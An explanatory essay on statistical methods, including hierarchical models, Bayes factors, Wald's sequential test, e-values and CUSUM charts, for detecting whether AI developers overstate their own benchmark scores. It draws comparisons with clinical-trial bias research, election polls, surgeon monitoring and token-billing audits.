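They also derived a limit on how much an analyst can learn from flawed trials. Adding more trials averages out the differences between them, but not the average bias of their group. The same limit applies to a developer's own results. Suppose the developer in the example reports 84% for a new model that no outside body has tested. Subtracting the estimated bias gives 81.3%, but the bias estimate is still uncertain by 1.2 points, however many questions the developer used. *Do small studies add up?*, a forum post, makes a similar point about a whole research literature. If a Bayesian analysis includes one bias term that all the studies share, many weak studies can raise confidence only up to a limit, and a single better study can then reverse the conclusion.

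Estimating average bias precisely can require a lot of data. *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (2012) reports results for 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses from BRANDO, a study of bias in clinical trials. The study used Bayesian hierarchical models to compare trials that had a particular weakness with trials that didn't. It measured the difference as a ratio of odds ratios, which is below 1 if the weaker trials show larger benefits. The ratio was 0.87 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.96) for trials without clear double-blinding, in which patients or staff may have known who received the treatment. These trials exaggerated benefits by 13% on average, and their results also varied more.

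Trials with inadequate or unclear randomisation had a ratio of 0.89, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.96. An early analysis from a later study, ROBES, found a similar ratio of 0.91 for trials with high or unclear risk of bias in their randomisation. It covered 2,815 trials in 256 meta-analyses (Savovic, Turner and colleagues, 2015, *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials*).

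In BRANDO, the bias came mainly from trials with subjectively assessed outcomes, and there was little evidence of it for deaths and other objective outcomes. If AI developers behave similarly, tests in which a person or another model grades free-form answers should have larger gaps than multiple-choice tests. An analyst could allow for this by giving each kind of test its own mean. As in BRANDO, it would be hard to isolate the cause of a bias, because trials with one flaw often have others. BRANDO also estimated the variation between groups from 234 meta-analyses, whereas a study of AI developers would have perhaps six companies.

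Election polls offer a cleaner test because the vote reveals the right answer. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections in the United States. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most published margins of error implied. A hierarchical model separated the error shared by polls of the same election from the variation between those polls. The shared error averaged about 2 percentage points in absolute size.

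Gaps between developers' scores and outside scores can also share an error, for instance if one outside body tests every model with the same weak scaffold. The pollsters' shared error was visible only because the election result became known. AI evaluation has no such true result to compare against, since an outside score is another measurement. In a model of gaps alone, a shared offset becomes part of μ.

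### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have begun to use hierarchical models, though for a different purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed one of the main frameworks, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025). Test data have a nested structure, with repeated answers to each question, questions within topics and topics within broader domains. *HiBayES* models each answer as right or wrong, and treats the log-odds of a right answer as a sum of effects, such as the model's ability and the difficulty of the domain. It estimates related groups together, so a low score on one reasoning test also lowers the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method particularly for expensive tests of agents, which may produce fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

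HiBayES estimates how well models perform and how performance depends on conditions such as reasoning effort. It isn't designed to check whether a developer reported its results accurately. Luettgau and colleagues do mention differences between developers as a possible source of variation, but they mean that one company's models may perform alike.

Adapting the framework would be fairly simple in principle. The analyst would put the developer's and the outside body's answers into one model and add a term for reporting bias that applies only to the developer's own runs. This term could vary around an industry mean, as *m*ⱼ does. Using log-odds would also account for high scores having little room for inflation. A bias of 0.2 in log-odds adds about 3 points to a score of 80%, but only about 1 point to a score of 95%. However, this version requires the result for every question, which developers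 rarely publish, while the model of gaps requires only the two scores and their standard errors.

Pilditch, who also works at the Institute, came closest to pooling gaps when he checked software that stops a test early once the estimate is precise enough. Each of nine test settings produced two scores, one from the full run and one from the shortened run. A hierarchical model combined the nine differences and gave an average of +0.03 points, with a 97% interval from −0.2 to +0.3. The three settings whose differences were inconclusive on their own had large standard errors, and their estimates moved furthest towards the average. In effect, the check showed that a set of gaps had no important bias. But both scores in each pair came from the same run, so their differences were far less noisy than those between a developer's run and an outsider's.

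Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models work better than the alternatives when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. It also describes hierarchical models as "largely absent from AI evaluation practice". But the intervals from hierarchical models aren't always reliable. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

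### Can the prior decide the verdict?

A developer accused of bias will probably object to the prior, and it may have a good case, because a prior can produce a finding of bias from a record that shows none. Suppose a hostile analyst assumes that developers have an average bias of +3 points, with a spread of 1. A developer with four releases, a standard error of 3 on each gap and an average gap of zero would get an estimated bias of +2.1, with a 99% probability that its bias was above zero.

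A sceptical prior can have the opposite effect, pulling a large average gap close to zero. With an industry mean of zero and a spread of half a point, the developer whose gaps average +4 would get an estimate of only +0.4. The estimate would reach +2 only after 36 releases with the same average.

A prior can settle a comparison even when nobody chose it with hostile intent. For example, in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) simulated two models on three tests. The models had identical scores on the two large tests, but model B was truly better on the small one, where it got 115 of 200 questions right and model A got 100. An ordinary bootstrap interval for the difference in average score included zero, but the interval from a Bayesian model ran from 0.3 to 2.1 points in B's favour.

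Longjohn and colleagues present this as an advantage of using prior knowledge, and the verdict was correct. But their prior was equivalent to 4,000 earlier answers from each model, with A at 50% and B at 52.5%. If the prior had put both models at 50%, the interval would have run from about 1.0 point in B's favour to 0.8 in A's, and the comparison would have remained inconclusive. A verdict that depends on the prior may be acceptable for choosing between two models when the prior knowledge is sound, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a company of misreporting.

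A very wide prior is only a partial answer. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises HiBayES for using uninformative priors, which ignore what evaluators already know. With six developers, a wide prior for the spread would also leave a lot of probability on values such as 10 or 20 points, so the model would hardly pool at all. The paper proposes using a set of priors instead of one, which produces a range of conclusions.

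Analysts can do something similar with any hierarchical model by repeating the analysis under several priors and publishing all the results. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* for a model that groups similar test prompts, and found that the results changed noticeably only under particularly informative priors. They had many more prompts than there are AI developers, so a model of reporting bias would probably be more sensitive to the prior. In the four-release example, the probability of a bias above 2 points rises from 31% to 87% as the spread increases from 1 to 4. An accusation that holds for every plausible spread is much harder to dismiss than one that needs a spread of 4.

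The analyst should also publish the priors before seeing the gaps, ideally after inviting the developers to propose their own. The analyst can partly check against the data whether to pool at all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, fitted models with and without partial pooling across five tasks and chose a hierarchical model because it better predicted results left out of the fit. With only six developers, though, such a comparison would often be inconclusive.

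A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence separately from the reader's initial opinion about whether a bias exists. It is the probability of the observed gaps under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. For the developer with an average gap of +4, the two hypotheses could be "no bias" and "a bias drawn from the industry distribution", which has a mean of +0.5 and a spread of 2. The observed average is 7.9 times as probable under the second. A reader who initially gave bias a 50% chance should now give it 89%, and one who started at 1% should now give it 7%.

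The Bayes factor also depends on how large a bias the analyst expects if there is one. It falls to 4.4 if the spread is 1 point and rises to 8.8 if the spread is 4. With a spread of 100 points it is 0.5, which slightly favours no bias, because much of the probability under the bias hypothesis then falls on biases so large that the data rule them out. Two readers who agree on the plausible size of a bias can therefore agree on the strength of the evidence, even if they disagree about the developer's honesty.

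The prior also matters when an analyst checks the results after every release. Pilditch cites the principle that a posterior stays valid whatever rule the analyst uses to stop collecting data, because it depends only on the prior and the data. The principle holds for what to believe given that prior, but it doesn't limit how often the analyst will accuse an unbiased developer, so repeated checks still add false alarms.

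## How does a sequential test decide when the evidence is enough?

A sequential test is a rule, fixed in advance, for checking the evidence after each new result and stopping once it is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War to help manufacturers check quality. An inspector who tests items one at a time can often stop after far fewer items than a fixed sample would require. When testing for reporting bias, each item is a release with a matched pair.

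### Wald's test

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the analyst first names a suspected bias, *d*. The running evidence starts at 1. After each release, the analyst works out how much likelier the gap is under a bias of *d* than under no bias, and multiplies the running evidence by that ratio. If chance errors follow a normal curve with standard error *s*, the ratio for a gap *g* is one normal curve divided by another:

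factor = exp(−(*g* − *d*)²/2*s*²) ÷ exp(−*g*²/2*s*²) = exp(*dg*/*s*² − *d*²/2*s*²)

Suppose the suspected bias is 2 points and each gap has a standard error of 3. A gap of +3 gives exp(6/9 − 4/18) = 1.56. A gap of +1, halfway between no bias and the suspected bias, leaves the evidence unchanged, and anything lower reduces it. Five invented releases show how the evidence moves:

| Release | Gap | Factor | Running evidence |
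|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 3 | +5 | 2.43 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| 5 | +4 | 1.95 | 3.04 |

These gaps average +2, and five gaps of exactly +2 would also give 3.04, because only the total matters when the standard errors are equal. A steady gap of +2 multiplies the evidence by 1.25 with each release, so the evidence first passes the usual alarm level of 20 at the fourteenth release, when it reaches 22.4.

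Real gaps vary more from release to release. If the true bias is 2 points, a tenth of all series reach the alarm by the fifth release and about half by the twelfth, but another tenth take more than 30 releases.

Wald's original test also has a lower limit, at which the analyst stops and concludes that there is no bias of the suspected size. For an analyst who accepts a 20% risk of missing a 2-point bias, the limit is about 0.2, and the test reaches it at the eighth release if every gap is zero. A regulator that intends to keep watching a developer would probably drop the lower limit.

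We can apply the test to Epoch AI's eight GPQA Diamond gaps, taken in order of release, each with its own standard error. For a suspected industry-wide bias of 2 points, the running evidence starts at 1, never rises above it, and ends at 0.45. For a suspected bias of 1 point, it ends at 1.2. The eight gaps are therefore slight evidence against a 2-point bias and almost no evidence either way about a 1-point bias, which agrees with the pooled interval.

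### Why the alarm level is 20

If there is no bias, the factor for each release averages exactly 1, so the evidence does not grow on average, however long the series runs. In the example, about 63% of gaps would reduce the evidence, and the other 37% would raise it by just enough to compensate.

In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that if a quantity starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, point out that this result, known as Ville's inequality, came several years before Wald's test.

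A gambling example shows why this is true. Suppose a large crowd of gamblers each start a fair game with £1 and stop if they reach £20. A fair game can't raise the crowd's average holding above £1, so at most 5% of them can reach £20. If more did, their holdings alone would put the average above £1.

The 5% limit applies to the whole series of checks rather than to each one. An analyst can therefore check after every release, or stop for a year and start again, without pushing the false-alarm rate above 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% raises the alarm level to 100, which a steady gap of +2 reaches at the twenty-first release instead of the fourteenth. The actual false-alarm rate is usually below the limit because the evidence tends to jump past the alarm level instead of landing exactly on it. In the example with the 5% limit, the rate is about 3.4%, even if the checks never end.

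Ordinary significance tests don't have this protection, but researchers often check whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this.

### Evidence as winnings

Wald's ratio is an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis (here, that there is no bias). The name is a few years old, but statisticians have used such quantities for much longer. The ALL-IN intervals for open-ended meta-analysis are based on the same theory.

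Ramdas and colleagues explain e-values as bets. A sceptic starts with £1 and, before each result, stakes all the money they have on a bet whose payout depends on that result. The bet must be priced so that, if the null hypothesis were true, it would return no more than the stake on average. The more money the sceptic ends up with, the stronger the evidence against the null hypothesis. If a developer's reporting were unbiased, a sceptic betting against its accuracy would have at most a 5% chance of turning £1 into £20. A sceptic who does so has either been lucky or found something wrong with the claim that there is no bias.

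The false-alarm limit holds for any running score that is multiplied, at each new result, by a nonnegative factor whose expected value is 1 when there is no bias. Some of these scores grow faster than others when there is a bias. If the bias is exactly *d* and the normal model is right, Wald's likelihood ratio is the best choice, because its logarithm grows fastest on average.

A cruder bet uses only the sign of the gap, so it doesn't require a standard error. If positive and negative gaps are equally likely without bias, an analyst can stake 20% of the evidence on a positive gap, which multiplies the evidence by 1.2 after a positive gap and by 0.8 after a negative one. These multipliers average 1, so the evidence isn't expected to grow when there is no bias. With a true bias of 2 points and a standard error of 3, even the best stake on the sign needs about 70% more releases than Wald's ratio.

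That can be an advantage, since published standard errors for AI tests are often too small. If the true standard error in the example were 6 instead of 3, Wald's test would eventually raise a false alarm for about 40% of unbiased developers. Ville's inequality doesn't apply in that case because the factors no longer average 1. A shared offset between the two sides' test methods has the same effect.

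### A wrong guess about the bias

An analyst rarely knows how large a bias to suspect. For a steady gap of +2 and a standard error of 3, the choice has the following effect:

| Suspected bias | Factor per release | Release at which the evidence passes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.18 | 18th |
| 2 points | 1.25 | 14th |
| 3 points | 1.18 | 18th |
| 4 points | 1.00 | never |
| 5 points | 0.76 | never |

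If the guess is wrong by 1 point in either direction, the test needs four more releases. A guess of twice the true bias stops the evidence from growing, because a gap of +2 is then equally likely under either hypothesis. With a guess of 5 points, the evidence shrinks even though the developer is biased. Chance variation would still trigger the alarm in slightly fewer than half of all series, however long the analyst waited. It is therefore safer to guess too low than too high.

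A wrong guess about the size of the bias can make the test miss a real one, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee against false alarms. In the previous section, a hostile prior with a mean of +3 led to a 99% probability of bias for a developer whose four gaps averaged zero. In Wald's test, a hostile analyst who suspects a bias of 3 points would see the evidence against the same developer fall to 0.14. But the analyst must choose the suspected bias before seeing the gaps, because trying ten values and reporting the one with the most evidence would break the guarantee.

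One solution is to divide the initial stake among several guesses and add up the winnings, so the analyst doesn't need to know the right guess in advance. Ramdas and colleagues call this the method of mixtures. If the analyst puts a third of the stake on each of 1, 2 and 4 points and the gap is a steady +2, the total winnings pass the alarm level at the seventeenth release, three releases later than if the whole stake had been on the right guess.

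The shares don't have to represent anyone's beliefs. A Bayes factor has the same form if its null hypothesis is exactly zero bias and the analyst fixes the prior in advance. The Bayes factor of 7.9 in the previous section is therefore also an e-value, but it is well short of 20. Ville's inequality limits how often such a Bayes factor gives a false alarm. But Ramdas and colleagues warn that default priors quickly cause problems when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities.

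The analyst can also adjust the guess as the gaps arrive. The bet on the fifth release might use the average of the first four gaps as the suspected bias. This is allowed because the analyst chooses each bet before seeing that release's gap. But early averages are noisy. If the first gap were +5 and the analyst bet on a 5-point bias, a second gap of zero would erase 75% of the evidence. The analyst could bet more cautiously by using a hierarchical estimate. A poor prior would make the analyst wait longer but wouldn't increase the developer's risk of a false alarm.

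### What it costs to check at any time

Being able to check the evidence at any time makes a true bias harder to detect by a given date. With a bias of 2 points and a standard error of 3, an ordinary one-sided test performed only once needs 14 releases for 80% power. After 14 releases, Wald's test has raised the alarm in only about 59% of series, and it takes about 22 releases to reach 80%. Its average wait is about 15 releases, because some alarms come very early.

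Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar loss of power in simulated clinical trials with 20 planned looks at the data. An e-value test had 72.3% power, compared with 86.1% for a group sequential test, which sets its thresholds for an agreed schedule of looks. The group sequential test's advantage depended on that schedule and reversed under continuous monitoring.

An outside analyst can't fix the schedule of AI model releases in advance, which favours the e-value. A regulator that planned a single review of a set number of releases, such as the next 14, would do better with the ordinary test, provided it waited for all of them before running the test.

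The same method can also clear a developer. Sokolova and Sokolov describe a reciprocal test, which bets against the claim that a worthwhile effect exists. Here the null hypothesis would be a bias of at least 2 points, and the factor would be the inverse of Wald's ratio. If every gap were zero, the evidence would pass 20 at the fourteenth release. This gives an accurate developer a reason to cooperate with outside tests, because a long series of small gaps provides evidence that its bias is below 2 points, rather than merely failing to show bias.

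### When the bias begins later

Wald's test checks whether a bias has been present since the first release. But a developer might report accurately for years and then change, for example because a new team takes over its testing. The accurate reports will have pushed the evidence far below 1, and the biased ones must first bring it back up. After ten releases with a gap of zero, a steady gap of +2 would need 24 more releases to reach the alarm level, instead of the 14 it would need if it had been there from the start.

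A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) removes this delay. It adds up the logarithms of the factors and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + log of the factor)

With an alarm level of 3.0 (the logarithm of 20), the chart would signal at the fourteenth biased release, however many accurate ones came before. A developer could object that its good record no longer counts. That objection is fair when judging whether the company has been honest overall, but not when judging whether its recent reports can be trusted.

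Hospitals have used CUSUM charts to monitor surgeons. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) compares the CUSUM with a chart that plots expected deaths minus actual deaths. A surgeon can "build up credit" on that simpler chart and be far from the control limit when performance worsens. In one simulation, six patients in a row died after 93 operations at the normal death rate. At patient 100, the CUSUM was above its limit in every run, and the simpler chart was above its limit in 32% of runs.

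The simpler chart was sometimes quicker to detect a problem that was there from the start. When the death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1%, the simpler chart was above its limit at patient 25 in 8% of simulations, compared with 1% for the CUSUM. From patient 75 onwards, the CUSUM was above its limit in more simulations than the simpler chart.

Resetting the total also removes the 5% limit on false alarms, because another false alarm can occur by chance after each reset. A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually signal for every developer. Users instead choose the alarm level by the average time between false alarms. Steiner and Woodall used a level that gave one false alarm in about 1,300 patients. In the example of AI releases, a level of 3.0 would give one false alarm in roughly 170 releases by the same developer. According to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum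 (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, choosing the level is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting real problems quickly.

A test can allow for a bias that starts late and still keep the 5% limit by treating the start date as another unknown to bet on. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, divide the stake among possible starting points. If an analyst divided it equally among the first 20 releases, the bias that began after ten accurate releases would trigger the alarm at the 18th biased release, compared with the 14th for the CUSUM and the 24th for Wald's test. However, the alarm for a bias that was always there would come later, at the 20th release instead of the 14th.

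### Bristol and Shipman

Such monitoring might have prompted earlier action in two British medical scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, babies died at high rates after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients over more than two decades, and a public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones. In both cases, deaths mounted for years before anyone in authority acted.

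Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) later applied a version of Wald's test to the records in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*. Their version allows for each patient's expected risk of death, so that a doctor doesn't look dangerous just for treating very ill patients. They found that the test could have signalled in Bristol after the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, had raised concerns as early as 1991, but managers largely ignored him until a child died during an operation in 1995. The public inquiry began in 1998.

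For Shipman, whom police arrested in 1998, the test could have signalled in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and which death rate counted as normal. Analysts of reporting bias face the same choice of comparison when two outside bodies measure different scores for the same model. In a basic check for false alarms, the test also showed no significant departure from expected results for a team of London heart surgeons.

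The early date for Shipman was purely theoretical because, as Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) explain in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, nobody had data at the time on the death rates of individual family doctors' patients. They also ask how many innocent doctors would have triggered the alarm if the health service had monitored all 27,000 or so in England and Wales. A feasibility study for the Shipman inquiry tested 1,009 doctors on data from 1993 to 1999, with an alarm level adjusted for the number of doctors and for unexplained differences between their patients. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, triggered the alarm. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

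The chart had detected a real excess of deaths in all 12 cases, but it couldn't distinguish murder from an unusual group of patients. Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that an alarm should start a cautious investigation and that monitoring shouldn't be treated as whistle-blowing. An alarm about a developer's gaps would deserve the same caution, starting with a search for an ordinary explanation, such as a different scaffold.

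### An audit of token counts

Billing for AI is a closer parallel to reporting bias. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge a fixed price for each one. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and the customer can't see which split the model used. A provider could therefore report a split with more tokens than the model generated and charge for the extra ones.

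*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a betting test for whether a provider over-reports token counts. The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each reply, the auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts this estimate from the number the provider reported. The auditor then multiplies the evidence by 1 + *λE*, where *E* is the difference and *λ* (lambda) sets the size of the bet. For one of the models *λ* was 0.07, so a report 3 tokens above the estimate multiplies the evidence by 1.21, and one 3 tokens below multiplies it by 0.79.

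The alarm level is again 20, which keeps the probability of flagging an honest provider at or below 5%. The researchers ran 150 audits of simulated honest providers for each of three models, with up to 100 prompts per audit, and none produced a false alarm. Simulated dishonest providers, which added roughly one to three tokens to a reply, triggered the alarm after fewer than about 70 reports. Detection took fewer reports when the provider added more tokens. Detection was less predictable when the provider chose splits that looked plausible for the model and reported honestly when it couldn't find one.

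This bet doesn't assume a normal distribution, but the factor 1 + *λE* must never be negative for an honest provider. Artola Velasco and colleagues ran 400 trials with honest reports, found the largest *λ* that kept every factor positive, and used 90% of it. This requirement would be harder to meet for benchmark gaps. A gap could in principle be as low as −100 points, so *λ* could be at most 0.01 if the bet had to be safe in every case, and a steady gap of +2 would take 152 releases to reach the alarm. If the analyst could be sure that an accurate developer's gap would never fall below −10, *λ* could be 0.1 and the same +2 gap would reach the alarm at the seventeenth release.

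The audit also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a company with a private model would have to grant, and the researchers haven't tried it on real providers. Its biggest advantage over a test of reporting bias is that an auditor can collect 70 replies in an afternoon, while 70 releases from one developer would take many years. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that the test works on old bills that customers have saved, so a provider can't escape by becoming honest when an audit begins. An outside body could similarly retest a developer's older models, if they are still available.

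### Letting the results choose the next test

Zhou and colleagues designed betting tests for audits in which the auditor uses earlier results to choose what to test next and when to stop. The auditor looks for a failure mode, a sizeable group of cases on which an AI system performs below a set threshold. The null hypothesis is that no such group exists. Choosing the next case in response to earlier failures doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because each bet only has to be fair when the auditor places it.

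One evaluation of this method used a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The most powerful version of the test combined an adaptive estimate of the failure rate with a stake divided among possible starting points, and some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

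An evaluator of AI developers could use the same freedom to retest the companies or benchmarks with the most suspicious gaps so far. In an ordinary meta-analysis, that choice would cause accumulation bias. The evaluator would still have to include every gap it measured after placing a bet, since dropping the disappointing ones would make the bets unfair.

The figure of 20 observations depends on the failure being large. If the true accuracy in a category is 58% and the threshold is 83%, the best possible bet reaches the alarm level after about 17 cases on average. A developer's exaggeration is likely to be much smaller. If the threshold were a developer's claim of 84% and the model's true accuracy were 80%, the best bet would take more than 500 questions on average to reach the alarm level, and GPQA Diamond has only 198.

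Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues also test the claim that the auditor will eventually find a failure, and a system passes if that claim is rejected. In their simulations, auditors with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a failure mode, because they seldom looked where the failures were. A developer could likewise pass a long series of outside tests if the evaluator kept choosing benchmarks on which the developer had no reason to exaggerate.

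## Does pooling work if only one developer is biased?

An evaluator who watches several developers can ask whether any of them is biased, whether they are biased on average, or which of them is biased. A pooled result may answer only one of these questions.

If five developers each overstate their scores by 2 points, the average bias is +2. The average is also +2 if one developer overstates its scores by 10 points and the other four are accurate, so a pooled average can't distinguish these cases. If one developer overstates its scores by 4 points, another understates them by 4, and the rest are accurate, the average is zero even though two developers are biased. Strong evidence that at least one developer is biased doesn't show which developers are biased or whether the average differs from zero.

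If only one developer in five has a bias of 2 points, averaging across all five dilutes it to +0.4 points. With a standard error of 3 points on each gap, a one-sided test of the average at the 5% level would need about 350 gaps for 80% power, or 70 releases from each developer. Testing the biased developer alone would take 14 releases. If all five had the 2-point bias, three releases from each would be enough.

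### Maximum, average and product

An analyst can test whether any developer is biased by keeping a separate e-value for each one and merging them. The null hypothesis, called the global null, is that no developer is biased. There are three common ways to merge the evidence.

The maximum is the largest amount of evidence against any one developer. With five developers, a Bonferroni correction raises the alarm level from 20 to 100. Each unbiased developer then has at most a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, and the five chances add up to at most 5%.

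Averaging the five developers' e-values splits the stake equally between them and keeps the alarm level at 20. The average is always at least a fifth of the largest e-value, so it never raises the alarm later than the maximum does.

Multiplying the e-values is like staking all the winnings from one developer's bet on the next. Five e-values of 2 have an average of 2 but a product of 32. However, one e-value close to zero can cancel strong evidence from the other four. Ramdas and Wang note that the product has a large variance.

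*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares these rules and proposes a balanced test, which puts half the stake on the average and half on the product. The table below applies all four rules to five developers, using Wald's test with a suspected bias of 2 points and a standard error of 3. A round is one release from each developer. For simplicity, every biased developer has a gap of exactly +2 and every unbiased one has a gap of zero.

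| Biased developers | Maximum | Average | Product | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 rounds | 21 rounds | never | 24 rounds |
| 2 | 21 rounds | 18 rounds | never | 21 rounds |
| 3 | 21 rounds | 16 rounds | 14 rounds | 15 rounds |
| 4 | 21 rounds | 15 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds |
| 5 | 21 rounds | 14 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |

If only one developer is biased, the average needs 21 rounds, compared with 14 for a test of that developer alone. The extra seven rounds are needed because the biased developer isn't known in advance. The product, by contrast, roughly halves each round, because each unbiased developer multiplies it by 0.80 and the biased one by only 1.25. It grows only if more than half of the developers are biased. With normal chance variation, the product would still reach the alarm level in about a tenth of series with one biased developer, usually early on.

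The balanced test takes at most three rounds longer than the better of the average and the product. It is a sensible default for an analyst who doesn't know how widespread the bias is.

### Results for many streams

Bharti and colleagues designed their tests for auditing a machine-learning system on several streams of data, such as different groups of patients. They derived upper bounds on the average wait for an alarm. For a large number of streams *k* and a small false-alarm limit α, the main terms are:

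| Test | One biased stream | All streams biased |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | ln(1/α) + ln *k* | ln(1/α) + ln *k* |
| Average | ln(1/α) + ln *k* | ln(1/α) |
| Product | ln(1/α) + *k* ln *k* | (1/*k*) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | ln(1/α) + ln *k* | (1/*k*) ln(1/α) |

These terms show how the bounds grow, but they don't give the number of observations a test will need. The product's bound also includes a term that depends on the size of the bias and doesn't shrink as streams are added, so a test with a hundred biased streams won't necessarily detect the bias a hundred times sooner than a test with one.

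Simulations with 250 streams produced the same ranking. Each biased stream had a mean of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the alarm level was 100. When very few streams were biased (the paper gives the share as both 1% and 5%), the maximum, average and balanced tests were about equally fast, while the product test had not raised the alarm after 1,000 steps. With 30% of streams biased, all four tests took about the same time. With 75% biased, the product and balanced tests reached the alarm level within about 50 steps, well before the maximum and average tests.

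Bharti and colleagues also tested ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, on ten groups of images. Its predictions were off by at least 0.05 on average in eight groups, and the product and balanced tests detected this fastest. Because the errors had different signs, they averaged only 0.005 across the ten groups, so a pooled average would have missed them almost entirely. The researchers then corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy. This time the maximum and average tests detected the error fastest, followed closely by the balanced test. The product test took longer but still detected it.

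The product did better in some of these experiments than it would have with fixed bets, because the tests adjusted their bets as results arrived. On an unbiased stream, a fixed bet keeps losing log evidence, whereas an adaptive bet shrinks towards zero, so its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

Adaptive bets would help less with five developers. Suppose the analyst bases each bet on that developer's average gap so far and places no bet when the average gap is negative. With one biased developer, the product would reach the alarm level after about 43 rounds at its average rate of growth, rather than never, but the average with a fixed bet would reach it in about half that time. Few developers would release enough models for the bets to adapt much.

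*Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) proves that an evaluator can also retest one developer at a time, choosing each based on earlier results, and still test the global null without exceeding the false-alarm limit.

### When one evaluator measures every developer

The product is valid if the developers' gaps are independent, but they often won't be. If one outside body tests all five models and its scores are 3 points too low in one round, all five gaps rise by 3. The product then counts that single error as five independent pieces of evidence.

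Suppose half of the variance in each gap comes from an error that all five gaps in a round share. Even with no bias, the product's factor for each round would average 9.2 when it should average 1, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 22% instead of at most 5%. If the shared error made up only a tenth of the variance, the factor would still average 1.56.

The average doesn't have this problem, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, however strongly the gaps depend on each other. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) shows that the average is essentially the best rule that treats all e-values alike and assumes nothing about their dependence. Whenever another such rule gives a merged e-value above 1, the average is at least as high.

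But each developer's evidence must be valid to begin with, and averaging doesn't remove a shared offset.

If the analyst checks the evidence continuously, each developer's next factor must also average at most 1 when there is no bias, given everything the analyst has already seen about all the developers. This could fail if a fault in the evaluator's software affected its scores for a few weeks. The analyst could then infer from one developer's large gap that the next developer's would probably be large too, and time the final check accordingly. Each developer's evidence might still be valid on its own, if no developer released often enough to encounter the same fault twice, but the average across developers would not be.

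Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, demonstrate the problem using a test of whether a series of zeros and ones is random. One of their e-values was valid only for an analyst who saw just a summary of the data. When they stopped at the first run of five zeros, which requires seeing the series itself, that e-value averaged 1.39 on random series, above the limit of 1 for a valid e-value.

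Such evidence can be repaired with an adjuster, a formula that reduces it before averaging. One common adjuster uses √*M* − 1, where *M* is the highest value the evidence has reached. For a single developer, the evidence would have to reach 441 to give an adjusted value of 20. With a steady gap of +2, this would happen at the 28th release instead of the 14th. Testing all the models in a round together and checking the results only when the round is complete loses less evidence, provided that the evaluator's errors are unrelated from one round to the next.

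### Naming the biased developer

An alarm from the average or the product doesn't show which developer is biased. A hierarchical model estimates each developer's bias, but if only one is biased, it shrinks that developer's estimate towards those of the accurate ones. Testing each developer separately avoids this shrinkage but creates more opportunities for a false accusation, as repeated looks at the same data do.

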